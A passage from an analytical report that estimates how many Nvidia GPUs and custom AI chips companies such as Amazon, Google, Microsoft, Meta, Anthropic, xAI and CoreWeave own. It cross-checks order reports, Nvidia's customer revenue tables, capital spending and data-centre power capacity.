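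Nvidia sold an estimated 1.75–1.94 million packages in the quarter to October, so Amazon's 250,000 a quarter would be 13–14% of the total. Nvidia's output should grow over the two years, which would reduce Amazon's share. If output grew 30% a year from 1.85 million a quarter, it would average 2.35 million a quarter, and Amazon would get about 11%.

The same order can be expressed in dollars. Nvidia expects $40 billion per gigawatt for Rubin systems:

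$40 billion × 4.25 ÷ 1.5 million ≈ $113,000 per GPU

At that price, 250,000 GPUs would cost about $28 billion a quarter. Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the October quarter, so Amazon's share appears to be 26%, about twice its share of chips. This overstates Amazon's share because it values Amazon's order at Rubin prices, while most of Nvidia's October revenue came from cheaper Blackwells. A year of Amazon's order would be worth $113 billion, or 15% of the roughly $742 billion of revenue that Nvidia's forecast implies for fiscal 2028. Even 15% may be too high, because the $40 billion includes networking and Groq inference chips that Amazon might not buy in full.

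A share of 11–15% is believable. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025, so the order would mean a substantial but not extraordinary increase. Kress announced a deployment schedule but didn't say how much of it Amazon had already ordered. Amazon can afford the chips, so a delay seems more likely than a cancellation. Amazon may also have other orders with Nvidia, so the 2 million isn't necessarily a maximum.

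### Oracle's $40 billion

In May 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on roughly 400,000 GB200s for a data centre in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI would use. That is about $100,000 per GB200. A B200 package cost about $37,000, and even the price of a full rack worked out to only $44,000–49,000 per GPU.

Epoch AI cites a report that Google also ordered 400,000 GB200s, for about $15 billion, or $37,500 each. Oracle's reported order implies a price 2.7 times as high, which Oracle is unlikely to have paid for the same product.

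If the report was counting superchips, Oracle was buying 800,000 packages at $50,000 each, which is close to the rack price. But the Abilene site was designed for about 1.2 gigawatts:

| Meaning of "GB200" | Packages | Price per package | Power at 2.2 kW per package |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One GPU package | 400,000 | $100,000 | 0.88 GW |
| A superchip with two packages | 800,000 | $50,000 | 1.76 GW |

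Only the first reading fits the building, but it leaves much of the money unexplained, while the second fits the price. Nvidia's total data centre revenue, including networking, was about $55,000 per GPU in mid-2026. At that rate, 400,000 GPUs would bring it $22 billion, $18 billion less than the reported figure. The difference could be storage, other equipment, the server maker's profit or later purchases.

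The $40 billion is also unlikely to be one year's spending, because Oracle's total capital expenditure was about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, according to Epoch AI.

The figure of 400,000 packages is better for counting chips, though it is best treated as the planned size of the site rather than as chips already delivered. The $40 billion figure is a riskier starting point because, at $37,000 each, it would buy 1.08 million packages, roughly twice what 1.2 gigawatts could run.

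### Anthropic's $21 billion of TPUs

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in December 2025 that Anthropic had placed two orders for systems built around Google's latest TPU. One was worth $10 billion and the other $11 billion. At the estimated $12,000 that Google pays Broadcom for a TPUv7, the total would be:

$21 billion ÷ $12,000 = 1.75 million TPUs

But Anthropic was buying complete racks, which contain much more than TPUs. If the rest of a rack costs as much as its TPUs (an assumption for illustration), the rack price works out to $24,000 per TPU and the total falls to 875,000.

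Comparing both results with Google's supply helps to choose between them. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 TPUs for July to September 2026, up 65% from the previous quarter, implies about 485,000 for April to June. Assume that the first quarter matched the second and that the fourth is 30% higher than the third, in line with Broadcom's forecast for its AI chip revenue. The year's total is then:

485,000 + 485,000 + 800,000 + 1,040,000 ≈ 2.8 million

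| Price per TPU | TPUs in Anthropic's orders | Share of 2026 output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $12,000 (chip only) | 1.75 million | 62% |
| $18,000 | 1.17 million | 42% |
| $24,000 | 875,000 | 31% |

A share of 62% would leave Google with about a million TPUs for itself and its other cloud customers, fewer than half as many as it bought in 2025. It's much more likely that the racks cost well over $12,000 per TPU. Even 31% is a large share for one outside customer, so some of the TPUs may not be delivered until 2027.

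Neither order total shows how many TPUs Anthropic has received. The $11 billion order was for delivery in late 2026, so an estimate for the middle of the year should leave it out. The other order would supply at most about 417,000 TPUs at $24,000 each. At the same price, the two orders together would supply at most 875,000 by the end of 2026, and the real number could be far lower if Broadcom delivers late.

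These orders also affect estimates for Google. Epoch AI attributed all TPUs to Google in its data for 2025, but planned to revisit this because Broadcom would begin selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic. Adding 875,000 TPUs to Anthropic's holdings means subtracting them from Google's.

### What became of the Blackwell rack orders

The report that Google had ordered 400,000 GB200s dates from August 2024. The outlet behind that report returned to the subject in January 2025, when it put orders for Blackwell racks at $10 billion or more apiece for four buyers: Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. At $3.2–3.5 million per rack of 72 GPUs, $10 billion buys 206,000–225,000 GPUs.

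The racks had overheating problems, and according to Epoch AI, customers cancelled or delayed at least some of these orders. Blackwell sales still grew to about 3 million packages by October 2025. When one customer cancels during a shortage, another is usually waiting for the chips, whereas Cisco had no other buyers waiting in 2001.

A cancellation can therefore change one buyer's holdings a lot while barely affecting the maker's revenue. But it may not reduce the number of chips the buyer gets, because a company can replace GB200 racks with Hoppers or wait for B300s. Epoch AI presumes that the four companies bought both.

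Epoch AI puts Google's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025 at about 9%. Applying that to Blackwell sales through October 2025 gives:

2.54 million (Epoch AI's count) × 9% ≈ 230,000 packages

3 million (Nvidia's count) × 9% = 270,000 packages

Google had therefore probably received fewer than 400,000 Blackwells of all kinds 14 months after its order was reported, and some of those were probably B300s rather than GB200s. Adding 400,000 GB200s to Google's 2024 holdings would have been a serious mistake, since Nvidia sold only about 200,000 Blackwell packages to all its customers that year.

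The estimate of 230,000–270,000 partly depends on the order reports. Epoch AI had little direct evidence of Google's share in 2025, and it ruled out a large fall partly because of reports of big Blackwell orders. If Google padded or cancelled much of its order, the 9% share may also be too high.

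## What share of a year's output can one buyer get?

Nvidia names almost none of its customers, but it publishes its total sales to the largest ones. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia earned $48.7 billion of its $89.0 billion data centre revenue, or 55%, from hyperscalers. The other 45% came from neoclouds, AI developers, governments and ordinary businesses. In the quarter to October, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of $107.6 billion, or 56%, according to secwatch.observer.

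The split is based on who buys the chips rather than who uses them. Nvidia said that hyperscalers renting from AI clouds helped the second group's revenue grow, so hyperscalers use some of the chips in that 45%.

### One company changes category

With its July results, Nvidia moved one unnamed company into the hyperscale group "due to a change in their business model" and revised past quarters to match. Nvidia's table from the April quarter is still public, so subtracting the hyperscale revenue in that table from the revised figures for the same quarters shows how much the company bought, provided nothing else changed between the two tables.

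| Quarter ending | Hyperscale share, first table | Hyperscale share, revised table | Moved company's purchases | Its share of data centre revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 45% | 57% | $4.7 billion | 11.9% |
| July 2025 | 58% | 59% | $0.3 billion | 0.7% |
| October 2025 | 59% | 69% | $4.8 billion | 9.4% |
| January 2026 | 54% | 68% | $8.4 billion | 13.5% |
| April 2026 | 50% | 57% | $5.2 billion | 6.9% |

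Over fiscal 2026 (the first four rows), the company spent $18.1 billion, or 9.4% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. Outsiders rarely get such direct figures for one buyer. The company's share varied so much between quarters that an estimate based on the July 2025 quarter would have suggested it hardly mattered to Nvidia, while one based on the January quarter would have overstated its share for the year by almost half.

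The change also makes the trend easy to misread. On the revised basis, the hyperscalers' share fell from 68% in January 2026 to 55% in July. Comparing Nvidia's July figure with the first table's 54% for January would make the share look almost flat.

Nvidia hasn't said which company it moved. Benzinga (2026) reported that Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management connected the change with SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and has begun renting out a whole data centre. That would count as a new business model. But Munster estimated that SpaceX made up about 5% of Nvidia's total revenue in the July quarter and 3% in the April quarter, while the subtraction gives 6.3% for April. Either Munster's estimate for April was far too low or Nvidia moved some other company.

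### The customers Nvidia names only by letter

Nvidia's filings also give the share of revenue from each of its biggest customers, labelled "Customer A", "Customer B" and so on, and these shares often make headlines. Fortune (2025) reported that two such customers made up 23% and 16% of revenue in the quarter to July 2025. Microsoft and Meta are natural guesses for the two.

The customers Nvidia identifies by letter are its direct customers, many of which assemble servers for the final owners, which Nvidia calls indirect customers. Nvidia sold 22% of its fiscal 2026 output by value to a single direct customer. About a fifth of its revenue that year came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan, and Epoch AI presumes that much of this came from the server maker Foxconn, also called Hon Hai. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was for final customers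 in the United States and Europe.

Suppose an assembler buys 22% of Nvidia's output and passes on 9 points of it to Microsoft, 6 to Meta, 4 to Amazon and 3 to Oracle. Microsoft gets another 12 points through other channels, for a total of 21%. Someone who mistakes the assembler for Microsoft will put Microsoft's share at 22%, which is close only by luck, and won't be able to explain where Meta's chips came from. Listing the assembler as a separate owner alongside Microsoft's true 21% would count 9 points twice.

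The lettered customers' shares can also change when a hyperscaler moves an order from one assembler to another, even if its total purchases stay the same. In the first half of fiscal 2027, the three largest direct customers had shares of 16%, 15% and 13%, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). The fall from 22% to 16% therefore doesn't show that any owner's share fell.

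Nvidia's hyperscale figures are more useful because they almost certainly include indirect purchases. So much of its hardware goes through assemblers that hyperscalers' direct purchases alone could hardly account for half of its revenue. The figures are still partly estimates, because Nvidia works out who the indirect customers are from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data.

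### Bloomberg's and Omdia's estimates

To divide the hyperscalers' total among the companies, Epoch AI starts with two sets of estimates. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue up to January 2025, and Omdia estimated how many Hopper GPUs each company bought in 2024.

| Company | Bloomberg: share of total revenue | Omdia: Hoppers bought in 2024 | Omdia's count, scaled to revenue | Epoch AI: share of data centre revenue, 2024 |
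| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 18% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 8.4% | 11% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 7.4% | 8% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 6.3% | 8% |
| Oracle | – | 125,000 | 4.7% | about 5% |

The scaled column assumes that the five companies together had 45% of Nvidia's revenue. Omdia gives Microsoft 485,000 of the five companies' 1.2 million chips, so its share is:

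485,000 ÷ 1,199,000 × 45% ≈ 18%

Epoch AI chose 45% to be consistent with Bloomberg, so the similarity of their totals isn't evidence that either is right. Their agreement on the proportions is more informative, with Microsoft buying about twice as much as Meta in both sets of estimates, and Amazon and Google buying less than Meta. They disagree most about Google. Bloomberg's estimates from August 2024 had put Google ahead of Amazon, 7% to 6%.

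The last column is higher mainly because it leaves gaming and other products out of the denominator. Data centre products were about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and hyperscalers presumably bought little else, so a 19% share of everything becomes:

19% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 21–22%

Omdia's counts are probably too low. Epoch AI notes that Omdia's total for all of Nvidia's customers was well below its own, and suggests that Omdia may have covered only part of the year. Nvidia's later figures allow a rough check. In the first version of its table, hyperscalers made up 47% of data centre revenue in fiscal 2025, which is nearly the same period as calendar 2024. About 13% of chip revenue that year came from the H20, which American hyperscalers had no reason to buy. Their share of the revenue from other chips was therefore higher:

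47% ÷ 0.87 ≈ 54%

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hoppers in 2024, not counting H20s. The hyperscalers' 54% share would be 1.46 million, and Omdia's 1.2 million is 18% below that. A count that stopped around the end of October would be low by about that much. Nvidia's category may include a few companies besides these five, which would make the real gap smaller. Omdia's figures are safer for estimating the ratio between two buyers than the number of chips either one bought.

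### Making the shares fit together

The 2024 shares couldn't carry over to 2025 unchanged, because they didn't fit Nvidia's statements about 2025. Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers" brought in about half of its data centre revenue in most quarters of that year. Epoch AI takes this phrase to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta, which isn't a cloud company. Those four companies' 2024 shares add up to only 42%, so at least some of them had to rise.

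Epoch AI raised Oracle's share to 7–8% because the company was expanding rapidly, and raised Amazon's and Google's shares to about 9% each. It raised Meta's to about 13% because Meta's capital spending had grown too fast for a constant share to make sense. It kept Microsoft's at 21%. The resulting shares for Microsoft, Meta and Oracle are in a ratio of roughly 3:2:1, close to the ratio of their capital spending.

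For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia said that its top five cloud providers and hyperscalers, now including Meta, made up "a little over 50%". Epoch AI lowered all five companies' shares until they totalled 53%. If it lowered them in proportion, the results would be:

| Company | 2024 | Most of 2025 | Quarter to January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% | 18.7% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% | 11.6% |
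| Amazon | 8% | 9% | 8.0% |
| Google | 8% | 9% | 8.0% |
| Oracle | 5% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Total | 53% | 59.5% | 53% |

Without Meta, the middle column adds up to 46.5%, a little less than the half that Nvidia described. Epoch AI's explanation of its adjustments seems to lead to 11% for Amazon rather than the 9% in its summary. That difference of two percentage points matters little in a model this rough, but it equals more than a fifth of Amazon's estimated purchases.

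Epoch AI wrote its method in April 2026, before Nvidia published either of the quarterly tables, so the tables are a fair test of it. Weighted by revenue, Epoch AI's shares for the five companies add up to about 57% of fiscal 2026, compared with 54.5% in Nvidia's first table. Epoch AI's total for the year as a whole is therefore only about 5% too high.

Individual quarters fit much less well. Nvidia said that large cloud providers made up just under 50% of data centre revenue in the quarter to April 2025, but its first table shows 45% for all hyperscalers, a category that also includes the largest consumer internet companies. Similarly, Nvidia put cloud providers at 45% in the quarter to July 2024, while the table shows 40% for the larger group. Unless Nvidia made a mistake, its "cloud service providers" must have included companies that it later put in the other category. Epoch AI would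 then have raised its figures for Amazon, Google and Oracle to meet a target that was too high for them.

That matters most for Amazon and Google. Epoch AI thinks a share of 5% or less is unlikely for either company. It also doubts that either reached 15%, because Microsoft and Meta would then have received too few chips to match their spending. Estimates within that range still differ widely. If Google's share was 6%, it bought a third fewer Nvidia chips in 2025 than Epoch AI estimates.

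### From dollars to chips

A company with 21% of Nvidia's revenue will usually have slightly more than 21% of the chips, since hyperscalers pay less for each one. SemiAnalysis reports that they pay about 5–10% less for servers than neoclouds do. If d is the discount, h is the hyperscalers' share of the market and everyone else pays a price P, the average price is:

h × P(1 − d) + (1 − h) × P = P(1 − hd)

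Dividing a hyperscaler's spending by this average gives too few chips, because the hyperscaler really paid P(1 − d). The correction is the average price divided by the hyperscaler's price:

correction = (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50%, the correction is 1.03 for a 5% discount and 1.06 for a 10% discount. These increases of 3% and 6% are smaller than the discounts because hyperscalers buy so many chips that their low prices already pull down the average price.

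Take Microsoft's Hoppers in 2024, with a discount of 7.5%:

2.7 million × 21% = 567,000

(1 − 0.5 × 0.075) ÷ (1 − 0.075) ≈ 1.04

567,000 × 1.04 ≈ 590,000

The discount adds about 23,000 chips. For buyers that pay full price, the correction factor is 1 − hd, or 0.96, so a neocloud gets about 4% fewer chips than you would calculate from its share of revenue.

The H20 makes a bigger difference than the discount in 2024. Microsoft's 21% is a share of all data centre revenue, including sales of H20s to China. Epoch AI applies that percentage to the chips sold outside China, though Microsoft's share of those must have been larger:

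21% ÷ 0.87 ≈ 24%

2.7 million × 24% × 1.04 ≈ 670,000

A fair estimate for Microsoft is therefore 590,000–670,000 Hoppers, well above Omdia's 485,000. The H20 correction is close to zero for 2025, when H20 sales were about 2% of Nvidia's data centre revenue.

### The shares as a ceiling

Even when nobody knows how much a company bought, the hyperscalers' total limits what was left for it. Suppose someone says that a company outside the hyperscale group received 20% of Nvidia's output in the quarter to July 2026. Hyperscalers had taken all but 45.3% of it, so the company would have needed:

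20% ÷ 45.3% ≈ 44%

A buyer that took 20% of that quarter's output would have bought 44% of everything the hyperscalers didn't buy. At the estimated 1.6 million packages for the quarter, that's about 320,000 chips, and 20% of Nvidia's data centre revenue is $17.8 billion. Few companies outside the hyperscalers could spend that much in one quarter, let alone every quarter.

The company that Nvidia reclassified as a hyperscaler gives a sense of how much one buyer can get. While Nvidia still counted it outside that group, it accounted for 13.5% of data centre revenue in its best quarter. Over fiscal 2026, it made up about a fifth of the data centre revenue that didn't come from hyperscalers. A buyer outside the group would need more than twice that share of what hyperscalers don't buy to get 20% of total output.

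CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. Epoch AI estimates that it put about 247,000 GPUs into service in 2025. That is around 6% of the roughly 4.3–4.5 million packages Nvidia sold that year. A little-known company with a 20% share would be buying more than three times as many as CoreWeave.

Claims about total holdings are even more tightly constrained. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers own about 60% of the Nvidia computing power sold since 2022. Subtracting the shares of xAI and CoreWeave as well leaves roughly a quarter. Any other company with 20% of the total would own four fifths of that remainder.

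Many other buyers have to fit into the same quarter of Nvidia's sales, including dozens of neoclouds. Nvidia attributed 15% of its 2025 data centre revenue to "sovereign AI", its term for projects that build up a country's own AI capacity, although many of those buyers are probably neoclouds too. Chips smuggled into China also fall within this quarter, because Epoch AI assumes that none of them were diverted from the biggest American owners. It estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia had sold about 13 million H100e in total by the end of 2025, so a quarter is about 3.3 million, and smuggled chips could be almost half of that at the high end of the estimate.

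The same subtraction works inside the hyperscale group. If Microsoft had taken 35% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the October 2026 quarter, it would have spent $37.7 billion, leaving $22.4 billion for all the other hyperscalers. A year earlier, hyperscalers spent $35.1 billion on the revised basis. At Epoch AI's figure of 21%, Microsoft spent $10.8 billion of that and the others about $24.4 billion. The 35% figure would therefore need very good evidence, because it would mean that the other hyperscalers had cut their purchases in a year when Nvidia's data centre revenue more than doubled.

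The result depends heavily on which of Nvidia's tables the estimator uses. For the quarter to January 2026, outsiders account for 46% of revenue in the first table and 32% in the revised one. A buyer with 20% of output would need 44% of the outsiders' share under the first table and 62% under the revised one. The revised table suits most buyers, but the first is better for a claim about the moved company itself, because only that table treats it as an outsider.

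### Makers with few customers

A 20% share is very unusual for an ordinary Nvidia customer but can be normal for a customer of a smaller chipmaker. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of the MI300X chips that AMD sold in 2024, Microsoft about 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch AI treats these as high-end estimates, since it would be unusual for two buyers to take 80% of a product. For 2025, it uses a range of 30% to 60% for Meta's share.

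Custom chips are more concentrated still. Epoch AI attributes every Trainium to Amazon, and it expects Anthropic, the first big outside buyer of TPUs, to own 10–20% of those made in 2026. Broadcom's chief executive has described a gigawatt of TPU computing for Anthropic in 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that each TPUv7 needs about 1,700 watts of IT power:

1 billion watts ÷ 1,700 watts ≈ 590,000 TPUs

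This helps check Anthropic's $21 billion of orders, which would buy 875,000 TPUs at an assumed rack price of $24,000 per chip. If the gigawatt and the orders refer to the same equipment, the price is closer to $36,000 per TPU, and the lower count is more likely to be right.

### How projections from 2024 turned out

The same kinds of data can also be used for forecasting. By late 2024, published reports and informal estimates were enough to project each company's holdings at the end of 2025. The projection adds the Blackwells a company was expected to buy to its existing stock, counting each Blackwell as 2.2 H100s.

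Microsoft was thought to have 750,000–900,000 H100e and was expected to get about 850,000 Blackwells in 2025. Meta was aiming for 600,000 H100e by the end of 2024, and a forecaster could assume it would buy 80% as many Blackwells as Microsoft. Amazon had around 250,000 recent Nvidia chips by Omdia's counts and was expected to buy 360,000 Blackwells. xAI had about 100,000 H100s and might add 200,000–400,000 Blackwells.

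Google and Amazon needed another step, because they also use their own chips. One plausible assumption was that Nvidia would supply a third of Google's new computing power and three quarters of Amazon's. Google had 1–1.5 million H100e and had reportedly ordered 400,000 Blackwells:

400,000 × 2.2 ÷ (1/3) = 2.64 million H100e added

Its total would then be 3.6–4.1 million.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's actual holdings at the end of 2025 at about 5 million H100e, almost 4 million of them TPUs. Epoch AI's figure for xAI is 550,000. For Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the table below applies Epoch AI's shares to Nvidia's sales of about 3.3 million H100e in 2024 and 9 million in 2025, and raises the result by 4% for the discount. It then adds Omdia's H100 counts for 2023 and, for Amazon, its Trainium2s.

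| Company | Projection from late 2024 (H100e) | Estimate based on Epoch AI's figures (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 2.6–2.8 million | 2.8 million |
| Meta | 2.1 million | 1.7 million |
| Google | 3.6–4.1 million | 5 million |
| Amazon | 1.3 million | 2.1 million |
| xAI | 0.5–1.0 million | 0.55 million |

The estimates for Microsoft and Meta leave out their AMD chips, which could close much of Meta's gap. The method gives Google about 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips, which fits Google's published total once its TPUs are added. But the 1.2 million figure conflicts with a remark elsewhere in Epoch AI's documentation that xAI's capacity is between a seventh and a quarter of each top-four hyperscaler's Nvidia computing power. That would give Google at least 2.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips, and over 6 million H100e in all.

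The projection was furthest off for Google and Amazon, in both cases because of their custom chips. Its estimate of the Nvidia chips Amazon added in 2025, about 790,000 H100e, is close to the 840,000 implied by Epoch AI's shares. But it estimates only about 260,000 H100e for Amazon's own chips, while the 1.1 million Trainium2s sold that year were equivalent to over 700,000. A customer's share of Nvidia's output doesn't indicate how many chips it will get from Broadcom or build for itself.

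Microsoft's projection was accurate partly by luck. A forecast from the same period had Nvidia selling about 7 million GPUs in 2025, including 5 million Blackwells. That would have been 13 million H100e, and Nvidia actually sold around 9 million. Microsoft's 850,000 Blackwells, or 1.87 million H100e, were only 14% of the forecast output. Its real share was about 21%:

9 million × 21% × 1.04 ≈ 1.97 million H100e

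The forecast output was too high and the implied share was too low, so the errors almost cancelled. Correcting only one would have made the projection worse. For example, with the correct output and the same 14% share, the projection would have been that Microsoft added only 1.3 million H100e.

xAI finished at the bottom of its range, though Epoch AI's figure may understate what it had bought. Epoch AI counts mainly the capacity in working data centres, which lags behind deliveries. If the company that Nvidia moved into the hyperscale group really is SpaceX, it had spent about $22 billion by the end of 2025. At Nvidia's average data centre revenue per H100e in each year, that would buy roughly 900,000 H100e. The 350,000 above Epoch AI's estimate could be chips that xAI had paid for but not yet installed, or a sign that Munster has identified the wrong company.

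## Do the buyer's spending, power and buildings agree?

The estimates of buyers' holdings so far have mostly started from a chipmaker's output. But a company that owns 500,000 chips also has to pay for them, house them and supply them with around a gigawatt of electricity, so its accounts and buildings provide evidence that doesn't depend on an estimate of its share of Nvidia's sales.

### What capital spending can rule out

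The largest technology companies report capital expenditure (capex) every quarter, but they don't separate AI chips from everything else. In 2025 Microsoft spent about $110 billion, Google about $90 billion and Meta $72 billion, according to Epoch AI. Chip purchases must be well below those totals, because chips need buildings. In its data centre cost model, Epoch AI puts a gigawatt of IT power at $38 billion, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks. A company that spent its whole budget on new AI data centres would therefore spend about two thirds of it on equipment:

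chips bought ≤ capex × 2/3 ÷ equipment cost per chip

For Meta in 2025, at roughly $50,000 per Blackwell including its share of the server and network:

$72 billion × 2/3 ÷ $50,000 = 960,000 Blackwells

This ceiling rules out a claim that Meta bought 1.5 million Blackwells that year, which would have cost $75 billion, more than all its capex. But it's too high to test a realistic claim. Meta's estimated share of Nvidia's data centre revenue was about $24 billion in fiscal 2026, enough to buy 480,000 Blackwells, or half the ceiling.

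The trend is more informative. Epoch AI divided each company's estimated Nvidia purchases by its capex, and the result rose to about 30% in 2024 for both Microsoft and Meta. Meta's percentage would have fallen in 2025, during an AI building boom, if Epoch AI had kept its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue at 11% instead of raising it to about 13%. With the adjusted shares, Nvidia purchases made up about 34% of Meta's capex in 2025 and 36% of Microsoft's.

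Epoch AI used capex to set Meta's share, so it can't also use capex to confirm that share. It made a separate estimate that started from capex alone, which gave Meta 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue and Microsoft 18%. Both are about 15% below the shares it uses. That's close for such a rough method, but since both estimates are lower, the shares it uses may be slightly high.

Capex is much less useful for Google and Amazon because they buy so many chips of their own design. Google spent $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025. If TPUs are half the cost of the sites that house them, Google had about $65 billion left for everything else. If they are a quarter, it had $40 billion. Either amount is less than Meta's $72 billion, which fits the view that Google buys fewer Nvidia chips than Meta, but the range is too wide to estimate how many. Amazon spends more than any of the others, but a large minority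 of its capex goes to warehouses and the rest of its retail business.

### What leasing hides

Oracle's $35 billion of capex was about half of Meta's. But Oracle leases its data centres and told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex buys equipment for them, so a dollar of its capex buys more chips than a dollar of Meta's. Epoch AI allows for this by attributing 7–8% of Nvidia's data centre revenue to Oracle for most of 2025, instead of the 6% that its capex alone would suggest. On those figures, Nvidia received about 40% of Oracle's capex.

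Outside investors can also pay for part of a site. For example, outside investors co-own Colossus 2, the larger of xAI's two data centres in the Memphis area, so xAI's own spending would understate the chips there. When a hyperscaler rents capacity from a neocloud, the chip purchase appears in the neocloud's capex.

The hyperscalers' combined spending is a check on Nvidia's totals for 2026. Nvidia told investors in August that the top five hyperscalers would spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Its sales to hyperscalers were about $152 billion in the three quarters to October, or roughly $200 billion a year, a quarter of the capex forecast for 2026. That share is plausible, given how much Google and Amazon spend on other things. The 2027 forecast implies growth of 63%, a little below the roughly 70% that Nvidia forecast for its own revenue on the same call.

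### Revenue per gigawatt

Nvidia's figures for its revenue per gigawatt connect money with power. Multiplying them by the power each GPU needs gives Nvidia's revenue per GPU. (Vera Rubin is its name for systems that combine Rubin GPUs with its Vera processors.)

| Generation | Revenue per gigawatt | Power per GPU | GPUs per gigawatt | Revenue per GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | $18 billion | 1,472 W | 679,000 | $26,500 |
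| Blackwell (B300) | $25 billion | 2,258 W | 443,000 | $56,400 |
| Vera Rubin | $40 billion | about 2,830 W | 353,000 | $113,000 |

The first two power figures are Epoch AI's estimates of IT power, and the third comes from Nvidia's plans for PORTS-Pike. The Blackwell result is very close to the $55,000 per GPU estimated from Nvidia's sales in mid-2026. The Hopper result is too low, since an H100 or H200 sold for about $28,200 in 2024 without networking, and Nvidia should have earned nearly $33,000 with it. Nvidia doesn't specify whether its gigawatts include cooling. If they do, each gigawatt supports fewer GPUs, which would improve the match for Hopper and worsen it for Blackwell. It seems fair to allow for an error of about 20%.

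Even so, the figures can be used to test a claim about capacity. Nvidia said its neocloud partners would end 2026 with 8 gigawatts installed, up from about 3 a year earlier. At the Blackwell rate, the additional 5 gigawatts would bring Nvidia $125 billion. It earned about $140 billion from data centre customers other than hyperscalers in the four quarters to October 2026, which would leave about $15 billion from ordinary businesses. Nvidia's figures for equipment that carmakers, banks, manufacturers and health care companies run on their own premises also add up to $15 billion, over the 12 months to July. The exact match is luck, because the 8 gigawatts is a rounded forecast and an error of half a gigawatt would change the result by $12.5 billion. All these numbers come from Nvidia, so the agreement shows only that its statements are consistent with each other.

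### CoreWeave: from megawatts to GPUs

Dividing a company's power capacity by the power per chip gives a direct count:

GPUs = IT power ÷ IT power per GPU

To estimate the number of chips from power capacity, divide by the power used by each chip and its supporting equipment. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but its share of the server brings that to 1,275 watts. Switches, storage and other computing equipment add about 14%, for a total of 1,454 watts. Dividing by 700 would more than double the estimated number of chips.

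If a power figure covers the whole building, including cooling, Epoch AI divides it by 1.2 for hyperscalers and by 1.4 for most others to get IT power. One gigawatt of IT power runs 443,000 B300s, while one gigawatt for a whole building runs only 316,000 at the 1.4 ratio.

CoreWeave is the best case for testing the method because it has disclosed both numbers:

| End of year | GPUs | Power capacity |
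| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW |
| 2025 | not disclosed | 850 MW |

In 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts:

290 MW ÷ 197,000 = 1,472 W per added GPU

Nearly all of those GPUs were H100s and H200s, so 1,472 watts is a measured value for a Hopper in a working fleet, 1% above the 1,454 watts calculated from the server's specifications. The result also supports Epoch AI's assumption that CoreWeave's capacity figure refers to IT power. If the 290 megawatts had included cooling, even the lower ratio of 1.2 would leave 1,227 watts per GPU, less than the server alone needs.

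CoreWeave added another 490 megawatts in 2025. That would run 333,000 Hoppers or 217,000 B300s, so the answer depends on what it bought. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix as Nvidia's other customers outside China, after a short lag for installation. It gives a B200 2,080 watts and a B300 2,258 watts, and estimates 247,000 new GPUs:

250,000 + 247,000 = 497,000 GPUs

These are equivalent to about 781,000 H100s. The 90% interval for the new GPUs is 237,000–258,000, which looks too narrow. The interval allows for errors in the lag, in Nvidia's sales mix and in the power of a Blackwell, but not for the possibility that CoreWeave bought a different mix from other buyers. If CoreWeave had bought only Blackwells, split evenly between the two models, it would have added about 226,000 GPUs. The total number of GPUs would fall by only 4%, because CoreWeave disclosed half of them.

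Epoch AI then checked the result against CoreWeave's revenue. It assumed that customers rented Hoppers for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, and that 80% of the GPUs were rented out at any time. The estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

A difference of 3% sounds like strong confirmation, but most of that revenue came from GPUs that CoreWeave had already disclosed:

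250,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours × 80% ≈ $3.5 billion

Only about $1.4 billion of the predicted revenue depends on the 2025 additions, and more than half of that new capacity arrived in the last quarter, too late to earn much. If CoreWeave had added 30% more GPUs than estimated in every quarter, the predicted revenue would rise by less than 9%. Renting out 90% of the fleet instead of 80% would raise it more. The revenue check therefore broadly supports the calculation as a whole but is a weak test of the year-end GPU count.

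A second check, based on computing capacity per megawatt at other sites, is weaker. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Abilene site provides 864 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave would have 734,000 H100e, 6% below the estimate being checked. But Abilene is a Blackwell site, and Hoppers use over 40% of CoreWeave's power. Colossus 2, another Blackwell site, provides about 1,175 H100e per megawatt, which would give CoreWeave almost a million H100e.

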